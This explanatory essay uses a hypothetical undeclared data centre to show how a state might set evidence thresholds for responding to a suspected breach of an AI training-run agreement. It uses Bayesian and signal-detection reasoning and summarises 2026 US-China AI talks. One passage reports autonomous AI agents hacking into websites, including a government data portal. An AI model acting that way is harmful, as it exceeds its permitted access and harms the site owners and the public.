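# How much evidence a state should demand before acting on a suspected violation of an AI agreement

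## The choice a state faces when evidence of an AI violation is incomplete

States that restrict a dangerous technology by agreement need to know whether the other parties are complying, but their evidence is nearly always incomplete. Satellite images, intercepted messages and inspection reports make a violation look more or less probable, but they rarely prove one. A government that suspects a violation therefore has to decide how probable it must be before acting. The government may punish a partner that has done nothing, or wait while a real violation succeeds. Most experience with this problem comes from nuclear arms control. No binding international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) development appears to be in force as of December 2026, so any AI example has to be hypothetical.

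In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed to declare every AI training run above a set size. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting an AI model's internal numbers until it performs well. A's analysts notice a long, windowless building beside a hydroelectric dam in B. It has a new substation and rows of cooling units, and B's declarations don't mention it.

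### What A can and cannot know

Proposals for AI agreements usually limit computing power because it is the only ingredient of AI that outsiders might be able to count. Training also takes algorithms and data, but anyone can copy those onto a drive. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and a large cluster needs a conspicuous amount of electricity and cooling. Governments already restrict access to chips without any agreement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

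Computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is what the parties worry about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems over time. A developer can also split one training run across several sites, none of which looks large enough to matter.

The agreement forbids undeclared training runs above the agreed size, not the building by the dam itself. B could be using the building to serve existing models to paying customers, run weather simulations, or carry out training runs below the limit. B might even have made a reportable run and filed the declaration late, which would break the rules but would not necessarily mean that B meant to hide the run.

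How long A can spend investigating depends on the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from starting a violation to gaining what the agreement was meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI. It could be more than a year if B still has to build the data centre and buy the chips, but perhaps a few months or less if the chips are installed and running. The end point is also vague, because developers cannot predict precisely what a model will be able to do. And once training is over, B can copy the finished model to another site very quickly, which it could not do with a stockpile of uranium, so destroying the data centre by then would achieve little.

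The evidence A can collect from a distance is mostly about the building, while the agreement covers the computation inside it. Heat and power consumption indicate that chips are busy, but not what they are computing. An informant may be mistaken or planted. Inspectors could resolve much of the uncertainty by examining the machines and their records, but B may refuse them entry to protect commercial or military secrets, even if it is complying.

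Even the accused government may not know at first what happened. Autonomous agents run by the American company OpenAI hacked into websites this year, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

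### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

A can act or hold back, and B has either violated the agreement or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | B has violated | B has complied |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts in time** | Correct response | False alarm |
| **A holds back, or acts too late** | Miss | Correct restraint |

A false alarm means treating a complying state as a violator. The damage depends on what A did. If it sent a diplomatic note, the only harm is some irritation. If it imposed sanctions, both sides lose trade and B will probably retaliate. B may also leave the agreement, and it would have a decent argument for doing so, since compliance did not protect it. In the worst case, A bombs a commercial data centre and starts a war over a violation that never took place. Other governments will also be more sceptical the next time A presents evidence, even if that evidence is good.

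A miss means failing to act against a real violation in time. B might develop a model far ahead of anything A has and gain a lead in weapons design or intelligence work that A cannot close. Or B might build a system it cannot control because it skipped precautions to stay hidden, and the harm could spread beyond B's borders. Other parties to the agreement would also learn that cheating works.

Acting against a guilty state and waiting when the suspected state is innocent both have drawbacks, even though each rests on a correct judgment. Confronting a real violator can still lead to war, so being right about the facts does not make every response sensible. The decision depends on how much better acting would turn out than waiting if the suspected state is guilty, and how much worse if it is innocent.

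How much evidence a state should demand depends on the response it is considering. Its options escalate from a private question to a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requested because of a specific concern), then sanctions, and finally a military strike. Asking a question on thin evidence carries little risk, but launching a strike on the same evidence would be reckless.

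### From a piece of evidence to a probability

A burglar alarm shows how evidence should change a belief. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house on one night in 1,000. The alarm goes off on 90 per cent of nights with a burglar and, because of the cat or a loose window, on 1 per cent of nights without one. If the alarm is ringing, how likely is it that someone has broken in?

If a house has a burglar alarm for 100,000 nights, and burglaries happen on about 100 of them, the alarm might go off on 90 of those nights and on 999 of the 99,900 nights without a burglary. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be real, or about 8 per cent, which is lower than most people guess.

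Three quantities do the work here. The *prior* is the probability of a burglary before anyone hears the alarm, 1 in 1,000. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a burglar than if there is none: 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, which is 90. The *posterior* is the probability after counting the evidence, about 8 per cent. The rule that connects them, Bayes' rule, is simplest in odds:

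$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 90 to 999, which is again a probability of about 8 per cent. If thieves are working through the neighbourhood, the prior for tonight might instead be 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. The same alarm still multiplies the odds by 90, so the posterior probability is about 83 per cent.

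For A, the prior is the probability that B is cheating, as judged before considering the photographs of the dam. It reflects B's record under other agreements, what B would gain by cheating, and whether B has the chips to spare. The likelihood ratio compares how often a violator would put up such a building with how often a complying state would. Two officials who agree about the photographs can still disagree about whether B is cheating because they started from different priors. If complying states would put up such a building as often as violators, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however dramatic the photographs are.

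Analysts can easily make two mistakes with this rule. The first is to count the same evidence twice. If they set a high prior because of the photographs, they cannot then multiply it by the likelihood ratio of the same photographs. Similarly, two intelligence reports that go back to one informant are closer to one report than to two. The second mistake is to treat the numbers as measurements. Insurers can estimate burglary rates from records, but nobody has a record of how often states cheat on AI agreements. The prior is therefore a judgement, and sensible people could differ about it by a factor of ten, though writing it down at least shows where they differ.

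State A then compares the posterior with its *evidence threshold* for a response, which is the posterior above which that response has a lower expected loss than the next milder one. A short formula gives the threshold in terms of the losses from the two errors.

### Trading one error against the other

Suppose state A's analysts combine everything they observe about a site into one suspicion score. Complying sites tend to score low and violating sites high, but some innocent buildings look strange and some violators hide well, so a graph of the scores shows two bell curves, one for each kind of site, with overlapping tails. State A must pick a cut-off and treat any site above it as suspect.

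To put made-up numbers on it, let complying sites average 40 and violating sites 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups.

| Cut-off | Complying sites flagged (false alarms) | Violating sites not flagged (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A government that promises to "never accuse the innocent" will miss many of the guilty. Only evidence that better separates violating sites from compliant ones can reduce both errors. If better inspections raised the average for violating sites from 60 to 80, a cut-off of 60 would bring both error rates down to about 2 per cent.

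A classic error is to read these percentages as posteriors, meaning the probability that a site is violating given its test result. Suppose A watches 1,000 sites and 50 of them are violating. With the cut-off at 50, A flags about 42 of the violators and about 151 of the 950 innocent sites. Roughly four out of five flagged sites are therefore innocent, even though the test classifies 84 per cent of each group correctly. A flag at that cut-off is a reason to investigate further, but it would be a very poor reason to attack.

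The mathematics of this choice comes from statistics and signal detection theory. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to fix a test's false-alarm rate and then make misses as rare as possible. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of the 1940s also took into account how much harm each error would do. Signal detection theory, which developed in the 1950s out of wartime radar, applied the same logic to an operator deciding whether a blip on a screen was an aircraft or noise.

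Unlike radar noise, a treaty violator can adapt to avoid detection. If B is cheating and knows roughly where the cut-off lies, it will try to score just below it by spreading the chips over more sites or putting them inside a plausible civilian facility. B therefore partly controls the shape of its own curve, and error rates that A estimated from careless violators will be too optimistic for careful ones.

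### Where US-China talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have started talking about AI risk but have not agreed to anything that could give rise to A and B's problem. They held their first AI dialogue in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts. In both, the stated purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither sets any limits or gives anyone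 a right to inspect.

Bessent was a little more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, went further. It described a November agenda on which the two sides would define what counts as a major AI risk and settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and it argued that failing to report should have consequences. If the two countries adopted a duty to report, each could suspect the other of breaking it.

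The public results of November fall well short of that. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and told reporters the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the formal dialogue. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. A fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was then days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official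 says* (2026).

The closest thing to a substantive limit is an understanding, which Bessent described on television on 20 November, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It would also be among the hardest limits to monitor from outside. Satellite images can't show whether an officer really weighed an order or merely clicked on a machine's recommendation, and most of the evidence another state could gather would be about equally likely whether or not the understanding had been violated.

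A state checking compliance with a limit on large training runs would at least have chips, buildings and power lines to examine. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was ["very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future"](The Straits Times).

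## How strong the evidence must be for each response: a suspected AI data centre

We can already work through the decision state A would face over the building by the dam, even though a binding AI treaty may be a long way off. Suppose A has four responses, which it ranks from mildest to most severe in a *response ladder*. It can do nothing; monitor the building more closely, with extra satellite passes and a formal question to B; demand that B switch off the suspected cluster of chips until inspectors have looked at it; or destroy the building with missiles.

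The loss from each response depends on whether B was violating the agreement, so A needs two figures for each. The figures below are illustrative and use a scale where 100 is the harm from a violation that nobody tries to stop.

| Response | Loss if B is complying | Loss if B is violating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 60 |
| Demanded pause of the cluster | 8 | 30 |
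| Strike | 60 | 15 |

Monitoring causes almost no loss if B is innocent. If B is guilty, it reduces the expected loss to 60, because A may find proof early enough to use it. Demanding a pause does more harm if B is innocent, because the data centre's owner loses weeks of business and B may start making demands of its own. It is also more effective against a real violation, though B could refuse or continue at a second site. The strike is the most effective way to stop a violation, but it still leaves a loss of 15 from retaliation and the damage itself. If B is innocent, the strike causes a loss of 60.

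### The threshold for each step up the ladder

Let $p$ be the posterior probability of a violation. A response that loses $c$ if B is complying and $v$ if B is violating has an expected loss of

$$(1-p)\,c + p\,v$$

When A compares a response with the next milder one, only two differences matter. Let $E$ be the extra loss from the severer response if B is complying, and $S$ the loss it saves if B is violating. The severer response is better when the expected saving exceeds the expected extra loss, that is, when $pS > (1-p)E$. Solving for $p$ gives the evidence threshold:

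$$p > \frac{E}{E+S}$$

For the step from monitoring to a pause, $E$ is 8 − 1 = 7 and $S$ is 60 − 30 = 30, so the threshold is 7/37, or 18.9 per cent.

| Step | $E$ | $S$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From doing nothing to closer monitoring | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| From monitoring to a demanded pause | 7 | 30 | 18.9% |
| From a pause to a strike | 52 | 15 | 77.6% |

Only the ratio of $E$ to $S$ matters, so doubling every figure in the loss table would change nothing.

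The strike threshold is high partly because A has better alternatives to a strike than doing nothing. If A could only strike or do nothing, $E$ would be 60 and $S$ would be 85, and A should strike at any probability above 41.4 per cent. "We can't just sit here" is a poor argument for a strike because it compares a strike only with doing nothing. At a posterior of 50 per cent, a strike has an expected loss of 37.5 and doing nothing has one of 50, but a pause has an expected loss of only 19.

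If A expects B to ignore a demand for a pause, A's loss from demanding one when the violation is real rises from 30 to 58. Demanding a pause is then never the best response, so A must choose between striking and monitoring, and the strike threshold drops to 56.7 per cent. A state that makes the intermediate responses useless by refusing every request therefore lowers the threshold for an attack on itself, even if it has nothing to hide.

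### From a threshold to a required strength of evidence

To find out how strong the evidence itself must be, A can put the threshold into odds form, where it is simply $E/S$, and divide by the prior odds. The evidence is strong enough when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{E/S}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The rule is old and appears in several fields. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit it to work on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Their version has four quantities (a benefit for each kind of correct decision and a cost for each kind of error), but these reduce to a single ratio, as they do here. They also note that a decision maker with a set of graded actions can set two or three thresholds at once, as A does with its ladder.

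In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved that, for a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, the test with the fewest misses at a fixed false-alarm rate flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. So A should rank suspicious sites by likelihood ratio and use the costs and the prior only to decide how far down the ranking to act.

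In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) derives A's rule for legal decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a power plant or approving a drug. He then rewrites the courtroom standards in the same form. "Preponderance of the evidence" means a posterior probability above 50 per cent, or odds above 1. If "clear and convincing" means 75 per cent, the odds are 3. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" might mean 90 or 95 per cent, or odds of 9 or 19. A's threshold for a strike corresponds to odds of about 3.5, a little stricter than clear and convincing evidence.

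Kaplow objects that the courtroom standards ignore consequences, and A's ladder supports his objection. If A applied "more likely than not" to every response, it could not demand a pause at a probability of 40 per cent, even though the expected loss is about 17 from a pause and 40 from doing nothing. Yet it could strike at 51 per cent, even though the expected loss is 37 from a strike and 19 from a pause.

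All of this assumes that the threshold does not affect B's behaviour. Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that when the threshold does influence whether anyone cheats, the best standard of proof depends on a different trade-off, between deterring harmful acts and discouraging innocent ones.

### One alarm and two priors

Suppose A's analysts have a test that combines heat, power use and satellite images. It raises an alarm at 90 per cent of sites with a forbidden training run and at 5 per cent of other sites, though real detectors may do much worse. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 90/5 = 18. The test raises an alarm for the building by the dam.

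An official whose prior was 2 per cent started with odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 36 to 98, a posterior of 26.9 per cent, which is above the threshold for a pause but far below that for a strike. The expected losses are 26.9 for doing nothing, 16.9 for monitoring, 13.9 for a pause and 47.9 for a strike.

A colleague whose prior was 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) would reach 81.8 per cent after the same alarm. That probability narrowly supports a strike, which has an expected loss of 23.2, compared with 26.0 for the pause.

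| Response | Ratio needed at a 2% prior | Ratio needed at a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Demanded pause | 11.4 | 0.93 |
| Strike | 170 | 13.9 |

Starting from a 2 per cent prior, A would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 170 to justify a strike. A test with the same 90 per cent detection rate would provide that only if it raised a false alarm at no more than about one innocent site in 190. A second alarm from a different sensor might also be enough, but only if the two sensors' errors are independent, so that their likelihood ratios of 18 multiply to 324.

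In the 20 per cent column, the ratio needed for a pause is below 1, so the second official should have demanded a pause before the alarm went off. If she didn't, either her real prior was below 20 per cent or she thinks the harm from a mistaken demand would be greater than 8. Her colleagues could reasonably ask her which it is before discussing a missile strike.

The absence of an alarm would also have been informative. The test raises no alarm at 10 per cent of violating sites and 95 per cent of complying ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. That result would have lowered the probability of a violation from the prior of 20 per cent to 2.6 per cent, which is barely enough to justify closer monitoring.

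### Where a prior can come from

Some disagreements about the prior arise because officials are answering different questions. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is conducting a forbidden training run somewhere, and B has ten buildings that could equally well house it. The prior for the building by the dam is then 2 per cent, so both officials could be right. After the alarm, the probability that this building is the site is 26.9 per cent, and the probability that B is cheating at this site or another is about 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure matters if A is deciding whether to confront B's government. To decide on a strike, A needs the 26.9 per cent figure, because bombing this building would not stop a violation at another.

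A prior for the country as a whole can start from B's incentives, but theorists disagree about them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, would be so dangerous for everyone that rational states would rarely need outside enforcement to keep an agreement. In this view the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint and defects mainly out of fear that the other will, which suggests a low prior. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the opposite worry, that defecting would be too tempting for an agreement to last. In its simple model, the temptation depends on how much a head start raises the defector's chance of winning the race and how much safety both sides would lose.

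*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts illustrative numbers on that temptation for two countries that agree to pause work on the most advanced AI. Compliance by both is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up back in the race. With these payoffs, cheating is the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below about 32 per cent. If the payoffs are roughly right, A's prior should depend heavily on how closely B thinks A is watching. A can't use the model to decide how to respond to an ambiguous building, though, because Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true.

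A can turn this theoretical dispute into a prior probability by weighting the two views. Say B would cheat with a probability of 2 per cent if its leaders see a trust dilemma, and 40 per cent if they see a prize worth seizing. An analyst who gives the first view a weight of three quarters gets a prior of 11.5 per cent, and one who reverses the weights gets 30.5 per cent. After the alarm, the same evidence raises these to 70 and 89 per cent, which are on either side of the strike threshold.

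B's record on past agreements is another starting point, but A has to decide which agreements count. If B broke one of ten, the rate is 10 per cent. If only four of the ten dealt with weapons, and the broken one was among them, an analyst could just as well say 25 per cent. And an agreement about chips in data centres may not resemble any of the ten.

Past inspections that found nothing should lower the prior, and should lower it more if they were likely to detect a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation. This assumes that the world has 2.5 billion chips and that the violation uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. If an inspection of that quality never produces a false positive, a clean result has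 a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and a prior of 10 per cent falls to 1.1 per cent.

That is probably too generous to B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheater who wants to avoid detection will choose the route least likely to be exposed. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent at hidden ones. A careful violator would use a hidden site, so a clean year would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lower a 10 per cent prior only to 8.2 per cent. It is also unclear how small a site must be to escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it acknowledges that active concealment needs more study.

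Even honest states will disagree about priors, because they hold different secret intelligence and different views of B. A government that wants an excuse to attack can also exaggerate its prior, and B's allies can understate theirs. When A asks other countries for support, it would do better to present the likelihood ratio separately and let them supply their own priors. They can question how often innocent data centres set off the alarm, but they cannot check A's general distrust of B.

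### Deciding over a range of priors

A does not need to settle the argument about the prior if every plausible value leads to the same response. For an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18, A's analysts can use each threshold to calculate the prior at which the best response changes.

| Prior before the alarm | Best response after the alarm |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14% | Do nothing |
| 0.14% to 1.3% | Closer monitoring |
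| 1.3% to 16.1% | Demanded pause |
| Above 16.1% | Strike |

A cabinet whose members hold priors between 2 and 15 per cent can therefore demand a pause without settling their disagreement. A disagreement between 2 and 20 per cent is harder, because the appropriate response changes at 16.1 per cent.

One option is to average the officials' priors of 2 and 20 per cent. This gives 11 per cent, which the alarm raises to 69 per cent, so A should demand a pause. But averaging assumes that both officials deserve equal weight, and someone will dispute that.

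A can instead compare how much it would lose under each response if it picked the wrong prior. If A strikes and the 2 per cent prior was the sensible one, its expected loss is 34.0 higher than with a pause. If A demands a pause and the 20 per cent prior was the sensible one, its expected loss is 2.8 higher than with a strike. Decision theorists call these differences regrets, and one standard way to decide when people cannot agree on probabilities is to choose the response with the smallest worst-case regret. This rule favours the pause here by a wide margin. The result depends on the loss table as well as the priors, so a cabinet that disputes the losses cannot rely on it.

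### Does a catastrophic miss justify acting on almost nothing?

Someone in A's cabinet will object that a loss of 100 is far too low, because B's undeclared system might escape human control or give B permanent military dominance. They will argue that if a miss could be a hundred times worse than the table's figure, A should strike on the slightest suspicion.

Multiplying the losses in the violation column by 100 lowers the threshold for a strike to 3.4 per cent. If B is violating the agreement, a strike now avoids 1,500 more in losses than a pause does, up from 15, while the extra loss if B is innocent stays at 52. The threshold is therefore 52/1,552. From a prior of 2 per cent, A would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, and the discovery of a windowless building with a lot of cooling might be enough. If A struck every site with a posterior of exactly 3.4 per cent, about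 29 in every 30 strikes would hit a complying state.

But the objection increases only the loss from an unopposed violation, and a strike could also be catastrophic, because bombing a major power can start a war. If the cabinet considers the worst outcome of B's data centre, it should also consider the worst outcome of the strike. Suppose the loss from a war is 10,000, the same as the loss from an unopposed violation in the enlarged table. A 1 per cent chance of war then adds an expected loss of 100 to the strike whether B is guilty or innocent, so $E$ rises by 100 and $S$ falls by 100.

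| Chance that the strike starts a war | Strike threshold | Ratio needed at a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 35.6% | 27 |
| 10% | 67.8% | 103 |
| 15% | 100% | No evidence is enough |

If the strike had a 15 per cent chance of starting a war, it would not be justified even if the violation were certain, because the expected harm from the war would offset all the harm the strike prevented. The alarm with a ratio of 18 would justify a strike if the chance of war were 1 per cent but not if it were 5 per cent, and I doubt that any government can tell those probabilities apart.

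A similar difficulty arises in Gan's model, where a country that discovers a secret advance responds by restarting its own AI development rather than by using missiles. When Gan uses risk figures from the scenario on which the model draws, which put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent, the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than respond. Catastrophic stakes can therefore raise the threshold for a response as well as lower it, because the danger that justified the agreement can also make restarting development too risky.

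The precautionary argument is much stronger for the milder responses. With the enlarged losses, the threshold is 0.025 per cent for closer monitoring and 0.23 per cent for demanding a pause. Even if demanding a pause carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same war, its threshold would be only 0.6 per cent. In a comparable example, Kaplow says it may be right to refuse a nuclear power plant a licence even when the probability of disaster is small. Refusing a licence means giving up electricity and money, however, and does not risk military retaliation.

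Doctors also act on low probabilities when a disease is much worse than its treatment. Some patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* reports that many physicians say they would start such a patient on blood thinners if the probability of a clot were 5 to 10 per cent. That implies that they consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. A is in much the same position when B refuses to let inspectors in, except that B can react to what A does.

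Precaution has a limit even for mild responses, because the loss of 8 for a mistaken pause assumes that A rarely demands pauses. At a threshold of 0.23 per cent, A might end up demanding that B switch off every large data centre it owns. B would leave the agreement long before A had made all these demands, and each further demand would cause a loss far greater than 8.

### What the invented figures are good for

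A sceptic could fairly say that users can get the answer they want from the formula by choosing its inputs. Raising the assumed chance of war from 1 to 10 per cent raises the strike threshold from 9.8 to 67.8 per cent, and no data exist to show which assumption is better. Users must also decide whose losses to count. If A ignored most of the harm to B's people and put the loss from a mistaken strike at 20 instead of 60, the threshold in the original table would fall from 77.6 to 44.4 per cent.

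Research on AI verification offers little help with the losses. *How to Catch a GPU* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* both stop at detecting a violation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also excludes enforcement. Gan models a response, but says that no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control. The results are sensitive to such assumptions. In the main example, an agreement remains workable until about month 19 of a pause. If the leading country expects to win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of 50, it remains workable only until about month 11, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

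The sceptic's point matters most when the answer lies close to a threshold or depends on a small chance of an enormous outcome, as it does for the strike. It matters less for closer monitoring, because the posterior probability of 26.9 per cent is more than ten times the monitoring threshold in the original table. A could be wrong about the costs by a large factor and still be right to monitor more closely.

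Refusing to use numbers doesn't avoid the problem either, since any standard of proof implies a ratio of losses. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio behind their choices, or unable or reluctant to reveal it. We can recover the ratio by working backwards through the formula from the standard of proof. Suppose A's government accepts the enlarged losses but insists on being 95 per cent sure before it strikes. That standard makes sense if it believes a strike would have about a 14 per cent chance of starting the war. Ministers, generals and diplomats can argue about whether 14 per cent is too high or too low, which is easier than arguing about what "sure" means.

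## How the threshold changes as breakout time runs out

So far, A has had to choose a response as soon as the alarm went off. A could instead request a challenge inspection, let the cluster keep running while inspectors examine the chips and their records, and decide once they report. The demanded pause in the loss table also ends with an inspection, but B has to switch the chips off first. Leaving them on does less harm if B is innocent, but gives the forbidden run more time to finish if B is guilty.

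### What an inspection is worth

After the alarm, the official with the lower prior put the probability of a violation at 26.9 per cent. Her best immediate response was the pause, with an expected loss of 13.9. Suppose an inspection adds a loss of 1 in effort and diplomatic friction, detects 95 per cent of violations, and wrongly reports a violation at 2 per cent of complying sites. A positive report would raise her estimate to 94.6 per cent, enough to justify a strike. A negative report would lower it to 1.8 per cent, and A should then do nothing.

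| Result of the inspection | Probability | Loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation found, A strikes | 25.5% | 15 | 3.83 |
| Innocent site reported, A strikes | 1.5% | 60 | 0.88 |
| Violation missed, A does nothing | 1.3% | 100 | 1.34 |
| Innocent site cleared | 71.7% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.05, and the inspection itself adds 1, so the expected loss is 7.05, about half that of an immediate pause. The inspection would be worth requesting even if it added a loss of up to about 7.9.

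This assumes that A still has time to act on the report. Let $q$ be the chance that a real violation succeeds because A waited. A then loses 100, instead of the average of 19.25 that a violation costs when the report arrives in time. Waiting and pausing are equally good when

$$7.05 + 0.269 \times 80.75\,q = 13.91$$

which gives a $q$ of about 32 per cent. Above that, A should demand the pause immediately.

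The limit on $q$ depends on the posterior. The colleague who reached 81.8 per cent wanted to strike, at an expected loss of 23.2. An inspection would reduce her expected loss to 15.5, but it is no longer worthwhile for her once $q$ exceeds 11 per cent, because she thinks a violation is more likely, and it could succeed in the meantime. When $q$ is below 11 per cent, both officials should ask for the inspection, so they no longer need to settle their argument about the prior.

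The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the inspectors are. If they detected only 60 per cent of violations and wrongly reported violations at 10 per cent of complying sites, waiting would save the first official only 0.4, and she should stop waiting once $q$ exceeded 2.5 per cent. Waiting for an inspection does not help if B refuses to let the inspectors in.

### Evidence that arrives in instalments

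Evidence often arrives gradually, so A may have to decide every week whether to act or wait. The mathematics of that choice grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained that a test could require thousands of rounds when an experienced officer would see the answer after a few hundred. Abraham Wald took up the problem and devised the sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops as soon as the product crosses an upper or lower limit.

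For 2 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses, the limits are roughly 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 and 0.05/0.98 = 0.051. Suppose A gets one thermal image of the building a week. A hot roof has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a cool one has a ratio of one half. A would conclude that B was violating the agreement once hot images outnumbered cool ones by six, and that B was complying once cool images outnumbered hot ones by five. A would therefore need at least six weeks to conclude that B was violating the agreement, and these counts hold only if the images are independent of each other.

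The sequential probability ratio test gathers evidence until it reaches one of two limits, each favouring a different hypothesis. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) explains that, for independent observations of the same kind, no test with the same error rates reaches a decision faster on average. It also shows that if the test stops exactly on a limit, the time it took gives no further information about which hypothesis is true. In that case, ministers have no reason to distrust a conclusion just because it took months to reach.

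*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) covers the more general case of several possible actions, with a loss for each wrong action and for further observations. At every stage, the decision maker compares the best action available now with the expected result of observing further before choosing. The inspection calculation above is one such comparison.

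Wald's limits stay fixed however long the test runs, which makes sense only if there is no deadline. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline that arrives at a random time. Their decision maker must identify which of two sources is producing a stream of signals, and incurs a small loss for each delay and a penalty if the deadline comes first. They proved that the two limits should move towards each other over time and eventually meet, so the decision maker should accept less and less evidence. In their simulations, more uncertainty about the deadline made the limits close in earlier, even when the average deadline stayed the same. A larger penalty also made them close in earlier, but the shift grew only roughly with the logarithm of the penalty.

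Only the falling threshold for acting carries over to A's decision. Frazier and Yu modelled perception experiments, in which the deadline ends the trial whichever source is the true one, and everyone notices when it arrives. If B is complying, no forbidden run is about to finish and A loses nothing by waiting past the supposed deadline, so A has no reason to clear B on weaker evidence as time passes.

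### The strike threshold over time

How far the threshold falls depends on the *response lead time*, the time between deciding to respond and the response taking effect. Suppose every response has a lead time of ten days, and an inspection takes three weeks from request to report.

| Remaining breakout time | What A can still do | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More than 31 days | Inspect first, then respond | 96.6% |
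| 10 to 31 days | Respond now, but not after an inspection | 77.6% |
| Less than 10 days | Nothing that takes effect in time | None |

In the top row, a strike is harder to justify because the best alternative is an inspection rather than a pause. At a posterior of 90 per cent, striking immediately has an expected loss of 19.5, compared with 16.1 for inspecting first. A should skip the inspection only when it is so sure of a violation that the report would hardly matter. Waiting is especially valuable before a strike because A cannot undo one, whereas it can withdraw a mistaken demand for a pause and apologise.

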